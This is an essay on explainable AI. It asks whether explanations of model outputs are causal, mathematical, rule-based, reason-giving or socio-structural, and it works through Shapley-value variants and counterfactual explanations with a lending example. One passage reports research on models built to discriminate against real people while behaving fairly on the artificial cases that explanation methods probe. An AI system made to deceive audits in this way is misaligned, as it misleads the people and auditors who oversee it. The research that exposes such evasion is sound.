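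But a fact can help to determine an outcome by being one of its causes. A company chooses to represent candidates by numbers, and if it had asked three managers to interview Nora instead, she might have got the job. The choice of a training objective is also an event with effects. The training data look like an ordinary cause of what the algorithm learned, so it is odd to say that questions about them have non-causal answers.

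A small calculation helps to separate the causes from the mathematics. Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers who earned 75,000, of whom 80 repaid. It trains a model that must give everyone in this group the same forecast p, between 0 (certain default) and 1 (certain repayment). The engineers choose to minimise the mean squared error, which is

0.8 × (1 − p)² + 0.2 × p²

This comes to 0.17 when p is 0.7, 0.16 when p is 0.8, and 0.17 when p is 0.9. The minimum is at exactly p = 0.8. If the engineers had chosen the mean absolute error, they would have minimised 0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p, which falls until p reaches 1, so the model would have forecast certain repayment for the whole group.

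A defender of causal explanation can say that the model forecasts 0.8 because of the records, the choice of error measure and the program that searched for the minimum, which are all causes. She can add that the search would have reached 0.8 from other starting points and on other computers. But she can't explain by causes why all those searches agree, because nobody could have intervened to make a different number minimise that formula. A causal account therefore loses nothing about the particular training run, but it leaves this general fact unexplained. That need not trouble Lewis, since his account concerns the explanation of events.

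The proof behind backpropagation is a weaker example. It explains why the procedure calculates the right adjustments, but the same proof covers every network trained this way, including those that would have hired Nora.

Much of the value of Kasirzadeh's hierarchy doesn't depend on the word "non-causal". An employer who believes that a candidate's dignity matters to the decision and that no number can represent it would object to the structural level, whatever philosophers call it. Kasirzadeh also warns that if we ask only for explanations that lay people can understand, companies may be able to hide the main reason for a decision. This is a good reason to ask more questions, many of which will have causal answers.

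### Models as mathematical objects

Buijsman's argument applies more widely than Kasirzadeh's, because it covers even the question of which inputs led to an output. Some philosophers describe what happens as a medical image passes through the layers of a network as a causal process. Buijsman agrees that this process happens in the computer, but denies that researchers in explainable AI are trying to explain it. Engineers define a model as a function from inputs to outputs and fit it to data with a mathematical procedure. People who want explanations want to know how that function behaves.

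He also argues that models are software, and that software is distinct from any machine that runs it. If a faulty chip made the lender's computer show a score of 210,000 for an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, we would say that the computer had malfunctioned, not that the model now gave a different score. Buijsman concludes that a model is an abstract object and, strictly speaking, contains no causes.

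On this view, an output still depends on its input. Buijsman removes the word "cause" from Woodward's four conditions on interventions and finds that a change of input can meet them. For example, the change affects the output only through the function. The function depends similarly on the training data. Some facial recognition systems did far worse on darker-skinned faces because their training data consisted mainly of light-skinned faces, and more representative data greatly reduced the difference.

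Equations have no direction, so it is less clear why explanations should run from inputs to outputs and not the reverse. Some philosophers answer that an output doesn't determine its inputs. Many combinations of income and savings could produce a score of 225,000, so there is no single way the inputs would have differed if that had been the score. Buijsman rejects this answer, partly because Lange objects that we can sometimes work backwards to a single input. If three children each got seven strawberries and two were left over, there must have been 23. Buijsman adds that some explainable AI programs search for the smallest change to an applicant's inputs that would produce an approval, and that such a program returns one answer once someone has defined "smallest".

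His own solution relies on the order in which a program carries out its instructions. The lender's program must read the savings entry before multiplying it by five, and must do the addition before reporting a score. If someone paused the program and overwrote the score, the entries would not change. Later values therefore depend on earlier ones, not the other way round.

This gives explanations a direction, but it weakens the claim that they are non-causal. A function only pairs inputs with outputs, so any order of steps must come from a procedure for computing it. Buijsman himself says that we can rely on the direction of causation in the machines that carry out these procedures. An opponent could fairly reply that the explanation was causal all along and that Buijsman has left out the hardware.

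Both sides can be right, because there are two different things to explain. As with Lewis's thesis, one is the arithmetic of the formula and the other is the event in the lender's computer. In either case, the applicant would hear that her income plus five times her savings came to 200,000, and that savings of 30,000 would have been enough. Buijsman does not try to change what researchers tell people, and he considers it a benefit that his view stays close to the steps they already take.

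He has a better case in an impossibility theorem about fairness. A lender might try to treat two groups equally by approving the same share of each group, by approving the same share of the people in each who would repay, or by refusing the same share of those who would not. Suppose that 80 per cent of group A and 90 per cent of group B would repay, and that in both groups the model approves 95 per cent of the people who would repay and 25 per cent of those who would not. It then approves 81 per cent of group A (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 25) and 88 per cent of group B (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 25). The difference of 7 points is a tenth of the gap between 95 and 25. If both rates must stay the same across the groups, the lender can remove the difference only by approving people who would not repay as often as people who would.

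A team that had spent a year trying to meet all three conditions would be in the same position as the mother with the strawberries. Someone could list the causes of each failure, but the theorem implies that the next version will fail too, and that the team must decide which condition to give up. Whether people look for a cause or a mathematical fact matters in practice here, because a team that looked only for causes would keep searching its data and code. Buijsman accepts that the order of instructions cannot give this explanation its direction, and suspects that different non-causal explanations get theirs from different sources. The theorem does not explain why the two groups repay at different rates, which is a causal question about the domain.

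### Rules

Lenders sometimes explain a refusal by citing a rule, such as "We refused you because our rules exclude applicants under 21." Early expert systems could give similar explanations by translating their inference rules into words. In *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, Yuan, Lim and Lu (2011) mention such displays of a system's reasoning when they collect arguments that some explanations in AI need no causal meaning. They don't take a side.

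An explanation by rule resembles Hempel's deduction from a law and shares one of its problems, which is that a valid deduction can include irrelevant facts. This lender refuses every applicant under 21, so it also refuses every brown-haired applicant under 21, and the refusal of a brown-haired 20-year-old follows from either rule. We can show that her hair colour is irrelevant by asking whether she would have got the loan with hair of another colour, which is the interventionist's test for a cause.

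Still, a rule can explain something without causing it. The 20-year-old is ineligible because, at this lender, being under 21 makes a person ineligible. Her age doesn't cause her ineligibility the way a rock breaks a window, just as Walt's antibodies don't cause his immunity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, philosophers generally regard explanations of what something is as non-causal.

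The explanation of why the lender sent her a refusal is causal. An engineer put the rule into the software, the software compared her date of birth with it, and a letter went out. If something goes wrong, the lender's decision may not match the applicant's eligibility. A clerk who misreads her date of birth may approve her despite her ineligibility. A bug may cause the software to refuse an eligible man of 40, and the rule doesn't explain his refusal even if the letter cites it. A lender who cites a rule should therefore check that the rule led to the refusal.

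### Reasons

When a loan officer refuses an applicant, we expect her to have a reason, such as a belief that the applicant would struggle with the instalments. A reason explanation cites the considerations someone based a decision on. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's output can be explained in this way.

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, thinks an automated decision can be explained without a causal account. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may treat a thing as having beliefs and desires if this helps us predict what it will do. We can predict a chess computer's moves much more easily by assuming that it wants to win than by following the current through its circuits. Zerilli imagines a neural network that scores prisoners for parole. Its "beliefs" include the facts about a prisoner and the generalisations it acquired in training.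 One might be that a prisoner is high-risk if the offence scores above 8 for seriousness and the prisoner is over 21. With a few such generalisations, anyone can work out that the network will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 as low-risk. Zerilli claims only that something in a network can play the role of beliefs when we interpret its behaviour, not that networks literally have them.

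He also argues that we should normally hold machines to the standards we apply to the people they replace. A town council that bans tall buildings can explain that it wants to protect local recreation areas and believes the ban is necessary for this, and nobody asks for scans of its members' brains. Zerilli thinks such a short account should usually be enough for a machine too, provided that it predicts the machine's behaviour at least as well.

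Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a human often has to be directly responsible for a decision that an AI system supports, and that she can't be responsible unless she has an explanation of the system's recommendation. They think explanations that give reasons suit this purpose especially well, and they concentrate on cases where the human and the system disagree. For example, a loan officer who wants to approve an application that the system would refuse needs to know the reasons against approving it.

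Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both proposals. He finds that neither of two families of views about reason explanations fits a model. On causal or dispositional views, a person's reasons depend on states in her that lead her to act. But having a reason also involves a normative attitude, such as taking something to count in favour of an action, and Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's states could provide such an attitude.

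On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives it must be able to answer further questions about why the considerations it cites count. A loan officer who mentions low savings can add that savings carry a household through a bad month. If we ask why the lender's model multiplies savings by five, the only answer is that five fitted the records. Graff concludes that causal explanations are a better way to think about the methods of explainable AI, and that talk of reasons may encourage people to rely on models too much. He repeats the point in his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*.

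Zerilli could reply that he needs only patterns that predict a model's behaviour, and no attitudes, but then the words "belief" and "reason" add little to the explanation. He imagines a tool that associates a person's Hispanic heritage, and a sibling's conviction for union picketing, with high criminality. Knowing this would help the person challenge her score, but it would help just as much if nobody called the association a belief. It tells her which inputs raised her score, and that is a causal explanation (or a mathematical one, if Buijsman is right).

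*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* denies that human and automated decisions are equally opaque. One difference is that giving a reason can commit a person to it. An officer who has told one applicant that her savings were too low will find it awkward to approve another who has even less. An explanation that a program generates after a decision does not constrain the model's later decisions in this way.

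The people at the lender who chose the model and the cut-off do have reasons for their choices. "We count savings because borrowers who have them default less often" is a reason explanation, and it can be a good one even if savings have no effect on repayment. In a similar example from Yuan and colleagues, a friend tells you that it rained last night, and when you ask why, she may answer that the grass is wet. The wet grass did not cause the rain, but it gives her a reason to believe that it rained. Low savings can likewise be a reason to expect a default. Whether the lender's reason explanation is also causal depends on which family of views is right. On causal views, people's reasons explain their decisions by helping to cause them.

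### Social structures

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, look past the model and the institution to the society that produced the data. A socio-structural explanation cites social structures, such as institutions, norms and the distribution of resources, to explain part of a model's output. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance that a class of 50 will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. The quality of her exam is not enough to explain her grade, because a second exam of the same quality would not have earned a second A. She got the A because hers was the best exam and the teacher allowed only one.

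Smart and Kasirzadeh's main case is an algorithm that helped US hospitals allocate scarce care. Its designers used the cost of a patient's treatment as a stand-in for medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients therefore had to be considerably sicker to get the same risk score. Smart and Kasirzadeh say that the usual methods would probably have identified cost as an important input. But someone who knew only this would not have learned that Black patients' lower costs reflected poorer access to care rather than better health.

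The claim in the abstract of the *AI & Society* version that models are "not autonomous mathematico-computational entities" is easier to combine with Buijsman's view than it sounds. The hospital algorithm can compute a mathematical function even though social conditions explain why engineers arrived at that function and what its inputs really measure.

The social explanation is causal by the interventionist definition. If Black patients had had equal access to care, hospitals would have spent more on them, which would have raised their recorded costs and therefore their risk scores. Smart and Kasirzadeh seem to agree. They discuss three explanations from the philosopher Sally Haslanger of why women remain economically worse off than men, and describe them as referring to different causes: biology, women's own priorities, and an economic structure that puts women at a disadvantage.

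They also recommend socio-structural explanations because these suggest interventions. In an invented example, a hiring model subtracts 0.1 from a candidate's score for each year of a career gap. Forty per cent of the women have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, and 10 per cent of the men do, averaging one year. Averaged over all candidates of each sex, the deduction is about 0.10 for women and 0.01 for men. Once the company knows that women's greater share of childcare accounts for much of the difference, it can limit how much continuous experience adds to a score, or ask a person to review candidates who rank lower mainly because of a gap.

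Garfinkel's grading scheme allows an explanation that looks less causal. If we ask why 49 students did not get an A, the quality of their exams is irrelevant, because the number would have been 49 however hard they had all worked. Once the teacher has fixed the scheme, the number follows by arithmetic, as it did with the strawberries. A lender can create the same situation by lending to the 100 highest scorers instead of to everyone who reaches 225,000. "You needed more savings" may then be true of each person the lender refuses, but it doesn't explain why it refuses so many. To explain that, we have to mention the limit of 100, which somebody at the lender chose and could change.

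## Lists of key predictors and causal stories

A lender is more likely to tell an applicant "The main factors were your savings and your income" than to describe the society that produced its data. This is a key-predictor explanation, which names the inputs that counted most towards an output and leaves open how those inputs are related in the world. Laws that make lenders state their principal reasons for a refusal require roughly this. To produce such a list, the lender needs a feature attribution method, which gives each input a number for its share in an output. The lender then ranks the inputs by the size of their numbers and reports the top few.

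To give her a causal story, the lender would have to say which factors caused the outcome, in what order and through what steps. The lender might say, "Your employer cut your hours two years ago, and your income fell to 75,000. That left you less to save, so your savings reached only 25,000. Together the two figures gave a score of 200,000, and we would have approved 225,000." Unlike the list, this story includes the direction of influence, from income to savings, and the order of events. It also includes an intermediate step, since income affects part of the score through savings, and a contrast between the refusal and an approval.

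A list has its own contrast, but the applicant doesn't choose it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that the most popular attributions explain why the model gave this output rather than its average output. They object that the average may not be an outcome anyone would expect. For instance, in the population where half the applicants earn 75,000 and half earn 95,000, everyone scores either 200,000 or 250,000, and nobody has the average score of 225,000. In the lending example, the average happens to equal the cut-off. If the lender raised the cut-off to 240,000, the list would still account for the 25,000 gap between the applicant's score and the average, although she would be 40,000 short of the cut-off.

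### Shapley values

The attributions that Kumar and colleagues criticise are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. Suppose the members join one at a time. Each member's contribution is the amount by which the earnings change when he joins, and this may depend on who has joined already. Shapley therefore averaged each contribution over all the orders in which the members could join. In explainable AI, the inputs play the part of the members and the output plays the part of the earnings. The Shapley value of input i is

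φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the output we should expect if we knew only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, so the fraction is always one half.

Shapley values have four attractive properties, and no other attribution has them all. They add up to the difference between the output and the average output. If two models are added together, so are their attributions. An input that never changes v gets zero, and two inputs that always change v by the same amount get the same number.

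The formula leaves open how to calculate v(S). The lender's model can't run on an income alone, so someone has to decide what to enter for the missing savings. A common choice is to draw the missing entries at random from the population, whatever the known entries are, and average the resulting scores. For the applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, this gives:

| Known entries | Expected score |
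|---|---|
| None | 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000 |
| Income only | 75,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 215,000 |
| Savings only | 85,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 210,000 |
| Both | 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000 |

If we add income first, the expected score falls by 10,000, and adding savings then lowers it by another 15,000. If we add savings first, it falls by 15,000 and then by 10,000. Income gets −10,000 and savings get −15,000 in either order, so savings come first on the list. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a shortcut for models that simply add up weighted inputs, which is to multiply each weight by the person's value minus the average. For savings, that is 5 × (25,000 − 28,000) = −15,000.

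### Bringing in the order of causes

This calculation ignores income's effect on savings. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) think it therefore leaves out something people want from an explanation. They calculate v(S) by imagining an intervention in the domain that sets the known factors to the person's values, and letting the other factors respond as they would in the world.

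Two of the four expected scores stay the same, at 225,000 when nothing is known and 200,000 when everything is. Intervening to set savings to 25,000 does not affect income, which still averages 85,000, so the expected score is again 210,000. But intervening to set income to 75,000 also lowers average savings, to 0.3 × 75,000 + 2,500 = 25,000, so the expected score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000 rather than 215,000.

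| Order | Change due to income | Change due to savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 225,000 → 200,000: −25,000 | 200,000 → 200,000: 0 |
| Savings first | 210,000 → 200,000: −10,000 | 225,000 → 210,000: −15,000 |
| Average | −17,500 | −7,500 |

Income is now first on the list. Heskes and colleagues also divide each number into a direct and an indirect effect. Income has a direct effect of −10,000 through its own entry on the form. Its indirect effect, through savings, is −15,000 in one order and 0 in the other, for an average of −7,500.

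Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had earlier proposed counting only some of the orders. If one input is known to cause another, a user who is interested in root causes can insist that the cause always comes first. Only the "income first" row is then left, so income gets −25,000 and savings get 0. (Frye and colleagues calculate v(S) from the cases where the known inputs have the given values, without imagining an intervention. For income this makes no difference here, because nothing else in the example causes income. As *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) explains, observing a variable and intervening on it are equivalent only when the variable has no causes in the model.)

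The three lists don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions.

| Version | Income | Savings | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing entries drawn independently | −10,000 | −15,000 | How far did each entry on the form move the score from the average? |
| Causal Shapley values | −17,500 | −7,500 | How much did each factor matter, including its effects on the other, averaged over both orders? |
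| Asymmetric values, causes first | −25,000 | 0 | How much follows from her income, and what did her savings add to that? |

The zero in the last row means she has saved exactly as much as we would expect for her income. This can be worth knowing, as another applicant shows. He earns 95,000 and has also saved 25,000, so he scores 220,000 and the lender refuses him too. If we draw missing entries independently, his savings get −15,000, just as hers do. With causes first, his income gets +25,000 and his savings −30,000, because people on his income save 31,000 on average.

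Heskes and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted about 6,100 rentals for an October day and about 6,200 for a December day, both about 13 degrees. Drawing the features independently gave nearly the same explanation for both days. Causal Shapley values credited the season as well as the temperature, and so distinguished a day that was cool for October from one that was mild for December.

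Frye and colleagues show how much the ordering of factors can change a list of key predictors. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest value when they put age, sex, native country and race before factors such as marital status and occupation. Its value rose because sex predicts many of those later factors.

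But asymmetric values depend heavily on the assumed order. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is "yes". When the output is 1, ordinary Shapley values give each input a quarter. If we then assume that one input comes before the other, even though it has no influence on the other, the asymmetric values change to 0 for the earlier input and one half for the later one, while causal Shapley values stay the same.

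### One list, several stories

The story about the cut in hours assumed that income affects savings. The reverse is possible, since savings can earn interest. Family wealth might raise both, or each might affect the other. Heskes and colleagues constructed four causal models like these that all produce the same data. In the population of people who earn 75,000 or 95,000, where savings follow exactly from income, the four stories give the following causal Shapley values for our applicant:

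| What links income and savings | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income affects savings | −17,500 | −7,500 |
| Savings affect income | −5,000 | −20,000 |
| A common cause affects both | −10,000 | −15,000 |
| Each affects the other | −12,500 | −12,500 |

Independent drawing gives −10,000 and −15,000 under all four stories, because it uses only the formula, her entries and the population averages. A reader of that list therefore can't tell which story is true, though the effect of a raise on her score depends on it. If income affects savings, a raise to 95,000 would in time take her score to 250,000. If the two instead have a common cause, the raise would leave her savings at 25,000 and take her score to only 220,000, and the lender would refuse her again.

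Causal Shapley values vary with the causal story, but they can't be used to discover it, because whoever calculates them has to assume a story first. Heskes and colleagues accept that a full causal model is rarely available, so they ask instead for a rough causal order and a judgement about whether any factors left unordered have a common cause or affect each other. The result is still a list of numbers, and the applicant would also need those assumptions to turn it into a causal story.

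### The dispute over missing inputs

The causal versions arose from an argument about how to fill in missing inputs. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, which became the best-known software for calculating Shapley values. In theory, SHAP filled in missing inputs by conditioning, or averaging only over cases that share the known values. Because this is hard to calculate, they instead drew the missing inputs independently of the known ones and treated the result as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation.

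In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the approximation was right and the theory wrong. In their example, two inputs are always both 0 or both 1, and an algorithm outputs the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is one half above its average. Conditioning gives half the credit for this difference to the ignored input, because anyone who knows that input can infer the other.

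The lender can produce the same effect in the two-group population by switching to the equivalent formula, 2.5 × income + 12,500. Conditioning gives −12,500 for our applicant's income and −12,500 for her savings, although the new formula does not use savings. Independent drawing gives −25,000 for income and 0 for savings.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also object to crediting inputs that a model never uses. They add that the versions of the Shapley value differ so much that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning. Their proposal fills in missing inputs from a fixed reference case. But someone has to choose this case, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that setting every input to zero, an obvious choice, can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary.

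Independent drawing has the opposite fault. It creates impossible cases. In the census data, it can combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. In the two-group population, it combines an income of 75,000 with savings of 31,000, which nobody has. Kumar and colleagues object that a model has learned little about such cases, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet the explanation depends on those outputs. They cite work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases, so the explanations made the models look fair.

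The lender's two formulas illustrate the objection. Both give any real applicant the same score, but when inputs are drawn independently, savings rank first for one formula and get zero for the other. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the formulas really do differ, because if a clerk changes only the savings entry, one formula's score changes and the other's doesn't.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22", because conditioning has further problems. An exact calculation requires a separate distribution for every set of known inputs, and the number of sets doubles with each added input. The results also depend on what counts as an input. If the lender records savings twice, in dollars and in cents, conditioning in the two-group population splits the 25,000 three ways, so income's share falls from 12,500 to about 8,300. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions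 about effectively the same model.

Chen and colleagues reply that the two methods suit different purposes. They call independent drawing "true to the model" and conditioning "true to the data". They tested their claim with two experiments.

They trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by each method and set the top-ranked ones to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the ranking from independent drawing. This is unsurprising because, in a model of this type, independent drawing measures exactly how much setting one input to its average changes the prediction. The experiment measured predicted rather than actual default, so it can't show that anyone became more likely to repay.

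The other experiment used data on 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model fitted to these data was of a kind that tends to pick a few inputs from each correlated group. Conditioning recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the model had left out in favour of close correlates. This helps a biologist choose which genes to test. But conditioning gives credit to any correlate, whether or not it is a cause, so the tests are still necessary. In the lending example, it gives half the credit to savings, which have no effect on repayment.

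### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on one method since then. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still calls the question "a source of controversy". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents the same two options and compares them on US census data. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists reference values, independent drawing and conditioning as the most popular approaches, and uses conditioning throughout.

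Papers also use the word "interventional" inconsistently. Chen and colleagues apply it to independent drawing, because that corresponds to an intervention on the model's inputs. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) applies it to the option that follows the causal structure of the data, which is the approach Heskes and colleagues take. *Model Monitoring* classes the work of Frye and colleagues as interventional, while Chen and colleagues put it in the other category. A lender that reports "interventional Shapley values" could therefore mean either −10,000 and −15,000 or −17,500 and −7,500.

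*Null importance* (2026) defines separate measures for causal relevance, statistical association and usefulness for prediction. A feature is causally relevant to an outcome if intervening on the feature would change the outcome. By this test, savings are causally relevant to the score but not to repayment.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) uses causal knowledge in another way, measuring an input's importance by how well it predicts an outcome when the other inputs are fixed by intervention rather than merely observed. For example, a mechanic normally learns nothing about a car's battery from the fuel gauge. If she sees that the car won't start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. But if she has disabled the ignition herself, the failure to start is no evidence about anything else, and the gauge is uninformative again. *cc-Shapley* proves more generally that fixing other variables by intervention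 doesn't change an input's importance if those variables influence neither the input nor the outcome. It also acknowledges that interventional quantities are harder to estimate from data than ordinary predictions.

Other critics doubt that Shapley values measure importance at all. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that for some functions an input irrelevant to the prediction gets a larger value than a relevant one, and that a relevant input can get zero. A zero is not always a fault, though. If an applicant has exactly average savings, independent drawing gives savings a value of zero even though the formula uses them. Janzing and colleagues would accept this, because average savings don't explain why a score differs from the average.

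### Are key predictors merely correlational?

Sani and colleagues say that measures of feature importance usually rest on a "purely associational" view of explanation. That description fits their case, in which they want to explain image classifiers by features such as a bird's red wing feathers. The classifier's actual inputs are pixels, so red feathers may be correlated with an output without affecting it.

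The lender's income and savings entries, however, are the model's actual inputs, and drawing values independently amounts to intervening on them repeatedly. If we fix the savings entry at 25,000 for everyone and leave the income entries alone, the average score falls by 15,000. So −15,000 is a causal effect on the output, as Janzing and colleagues insist, but they make no claim about causes in the domain.

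The objection that these lists show mere correlation is correct about conditioning. When the lender uses only income, conditioning still gives savings −12,500, though the savings entry cannot affect the score. Whatever the method, an input's place on the list is no evidence that it affects repayment, because none of the calculations above used the repayment equation, even those that accounted for the causal link between income and savings.

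Nora, the rejected job applicant in Kasirzadeh's example, cannot tell from a list of key predictors alone whether those features caused her rejection or merely correlated with it. She also needs to know how the employer calculated the list.

### When a list is enough

In *AI and the Value of Explanations*, an article in a student philosophy journal, Robinson (2022) defends what he calls correlative explanations. He argues that people want explanations from banks, hospitals and governments mainly so that they can understand decisions, challenge them and do better next time. For these purposes, the general factors behind a decision and some counterfactuals are usually enough. A refused borrower who learns that the bank looks at credit history, debt and savings can judge whether it treated her fairly. If she learns that it also used her postcode, she may have grounds to complain. Robinson thinks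 that requiring specific causal reasons for every decision would burden institutions too much, and notes that universities reject applicants without giving such reasons.

The lending example supports much of this. If the applicant knows that savings and income were the main factors, she can check both entries for mistakes. If the lender adds that savings of 30,000 would have been enough, she also knows how far her savings fell short.

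Robinson's argument doesn't support calling the explanation non-causal. He describes feature importance methods as changing an input and observing what happens to the output, which tests for causes as interventionists define them. A counterfactual about the savings entry likewise describes what an intervention on that entry would do. Robinson does show that applicants can often manage without a causal story about the domain. His worry about the burden on institutions also applies much more strongly to such a story, because a computer can work out the causes of this output in a fraction of a second.

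A list of factors can also be too general. The lender could truthfully send "We consider your income and savings" to both the woman who earns 75,000 and the man who earns 95,000. But his income raised his score by 10,000 above the average, and only his savings counted against him. He needs the signs and sizes of his own attributions, or he may try to fix the wrong thing.

A challenge based on discrimination may need more than one list. If the lender's formula leaves out postcodes, the list made by independent drawing gives them zero importance, even if income varies so much between neighbourhoods that the lender's scores largely follow postcodes. Conditioning would reveal this pattern, which Chen and colleagues see as a use for the method, though they add that a simple check of correlations could also reveal it. Neither list would show whether the pattern is unfair, since that depends partly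 on why incomes differ between neighbourhoods.

Robinson makes exceptions for criminal sentencing and end-of-life decisions, where he thinks people are owed specific causal reasons, or an explanation from someone who can relate to them as an equal. But he wants a judge to weigh the defendant's intentions and negligence and disregard his demographic details. A complete causal story about a sentencing program would not show that anyone had done this. In these cases, people are asking for a reason explanation.

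## What caused the model's output

It may be impossible to find a judge's reasons in a sentencing program, but the causes of a program's output are easier to find. Anyone who can run the lender's model can change an entry on the applicant's form and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that institutions explain automated decisions, favourable or not, by reporting changes like this. Such a report, called a counterfactual explanation, states that a model gave a certain output because some inputs had certain values, and that it would have given another output if those inputs had had other values and the rest had stayed the same.

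Our applicant, with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, could receive two such explanations. An income of 100,000 with the same savings, or savings of 30,000 with the same income, would have raised her score to 225,000 and reversed the refusal. She can understand either explanation without knowing the formula. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and they argue that none of these aims requires showing people how a model works internally.

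### Searching for the nearest approval

The lender's formula is simple enough to solve by hand. A neural network usually isn't, so Wachter and colleagues search for the new inputs. Training keeps the recorded cases fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Their search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the inputs, looking for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual inputs, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered inputs x′, y′ is the output she wants, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The squared term penalises outputs that differ from y′, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, with increasing values of λ, until the output is close enough to y′.

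They calculate the distance by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (how far people typically lie from the median) and adding up the results. In the population where half the applicants earn 75,000 and half earn 95,000, this deviation is 10,000 for income and 3,000 for savings. Raising our applicant's income to 100,000 gives a distance of 25,000 / 10,000 = 2.5, while raising her savings to 30,000 gives only 5,000 / 3,000, or about 1.7. The search therefore moves toward the change in savings. With λ at 0.00000001, it stops at savings of 29,333, which leaves her score 3,333 short. With λ ten times larger, it stops at 29,933, which leaves her score only 333 short.

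Adding up changes in this way tends to favour answers that alter few inputs. If the lender added up the squares of the dollar changes instead, the nearest approved application would have an income of about $75,962 and savings of about $29,808, which is harder to explain.

The choice of distance also affects which cause the applicant hears about. If the deviation for savings were only 1,000, an extra 5,000 would be a distance of 5, and the search would return the income of 100,000. But her entries and the formula would be the same, so the causes of her score would be too. The nearest counterfactual is therefore a poor guide to which cause mattered most. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, found by starting the search from different random points.

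They tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For each student, they searched for changes to these inputs that would have produced the average predicted grade. At first the search treated race as an ordinary number and returned meaningless values such as −0.3. Once they restricted race to the two values in the data, the counterfactuals for Black students always changed their race to white. For one Black student with an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the search changed the grade average to 3.4, the exam score to 33.4 and the race to white.

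So the network's predictions for these students depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change their race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that race was irrelevant to the predictions for those students. A counterfactual includes only some of the factors an output depends on.

### Does a counterfactual name a cause?

Wachter and colleagues say their approach does not rely on knowledge of the causal structure of the world. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this idea to explanation: q explains a person's belief in p if she would not believe p if q were false. For example, if she trusts a man because he is a Capricorn, his star sign explains her trust, although it does not affect how trustworthy he is.

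The lender's model is in a similar position, since savings affect its score but not repayment. So Wachter and colleagues are right that they need no causal knowledge of the domain. But "With savings of 30,000 you would have passed" is still a causal claim about how the model's output depends on an entry. (Buijsman, who regards models as abstract objects without causes, would call the same dependence mathematical.)

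*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares these counterfactuals with the ones that economists and medical researchers study. An economist chooses the "if", such as whether a company advertises, and estimates its average effect on sales. Someone explaining a hiring model starts from the outcome, such as an invitation to interview, and looks for changes to one person's CV that would produce it. Shmueli and colleagues say that explanations of models rest on correlation, but also that they describe what causes a model to make a prediction. Both can be true, because the model learns correlations from its training data and its inputs then cause its predictions.

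Chou and colleagues review the main algorithms for finding counterfactuals and conclude that the algorithms are not based on a causal theory and give people spurious correlations. Baron replies by applying Woodward's definition of a cause to the model itself. In his example, a bank refuses a loan to Sara, who is 25, earns 60,000 and has 20,000 in savings. An extra 4,000 in income, an extra 4,000 in savings or being six years younger would each have reversed the decision. Each change alters one input and leaves the others at their actual values, so income, savings and age are all causes of the output.

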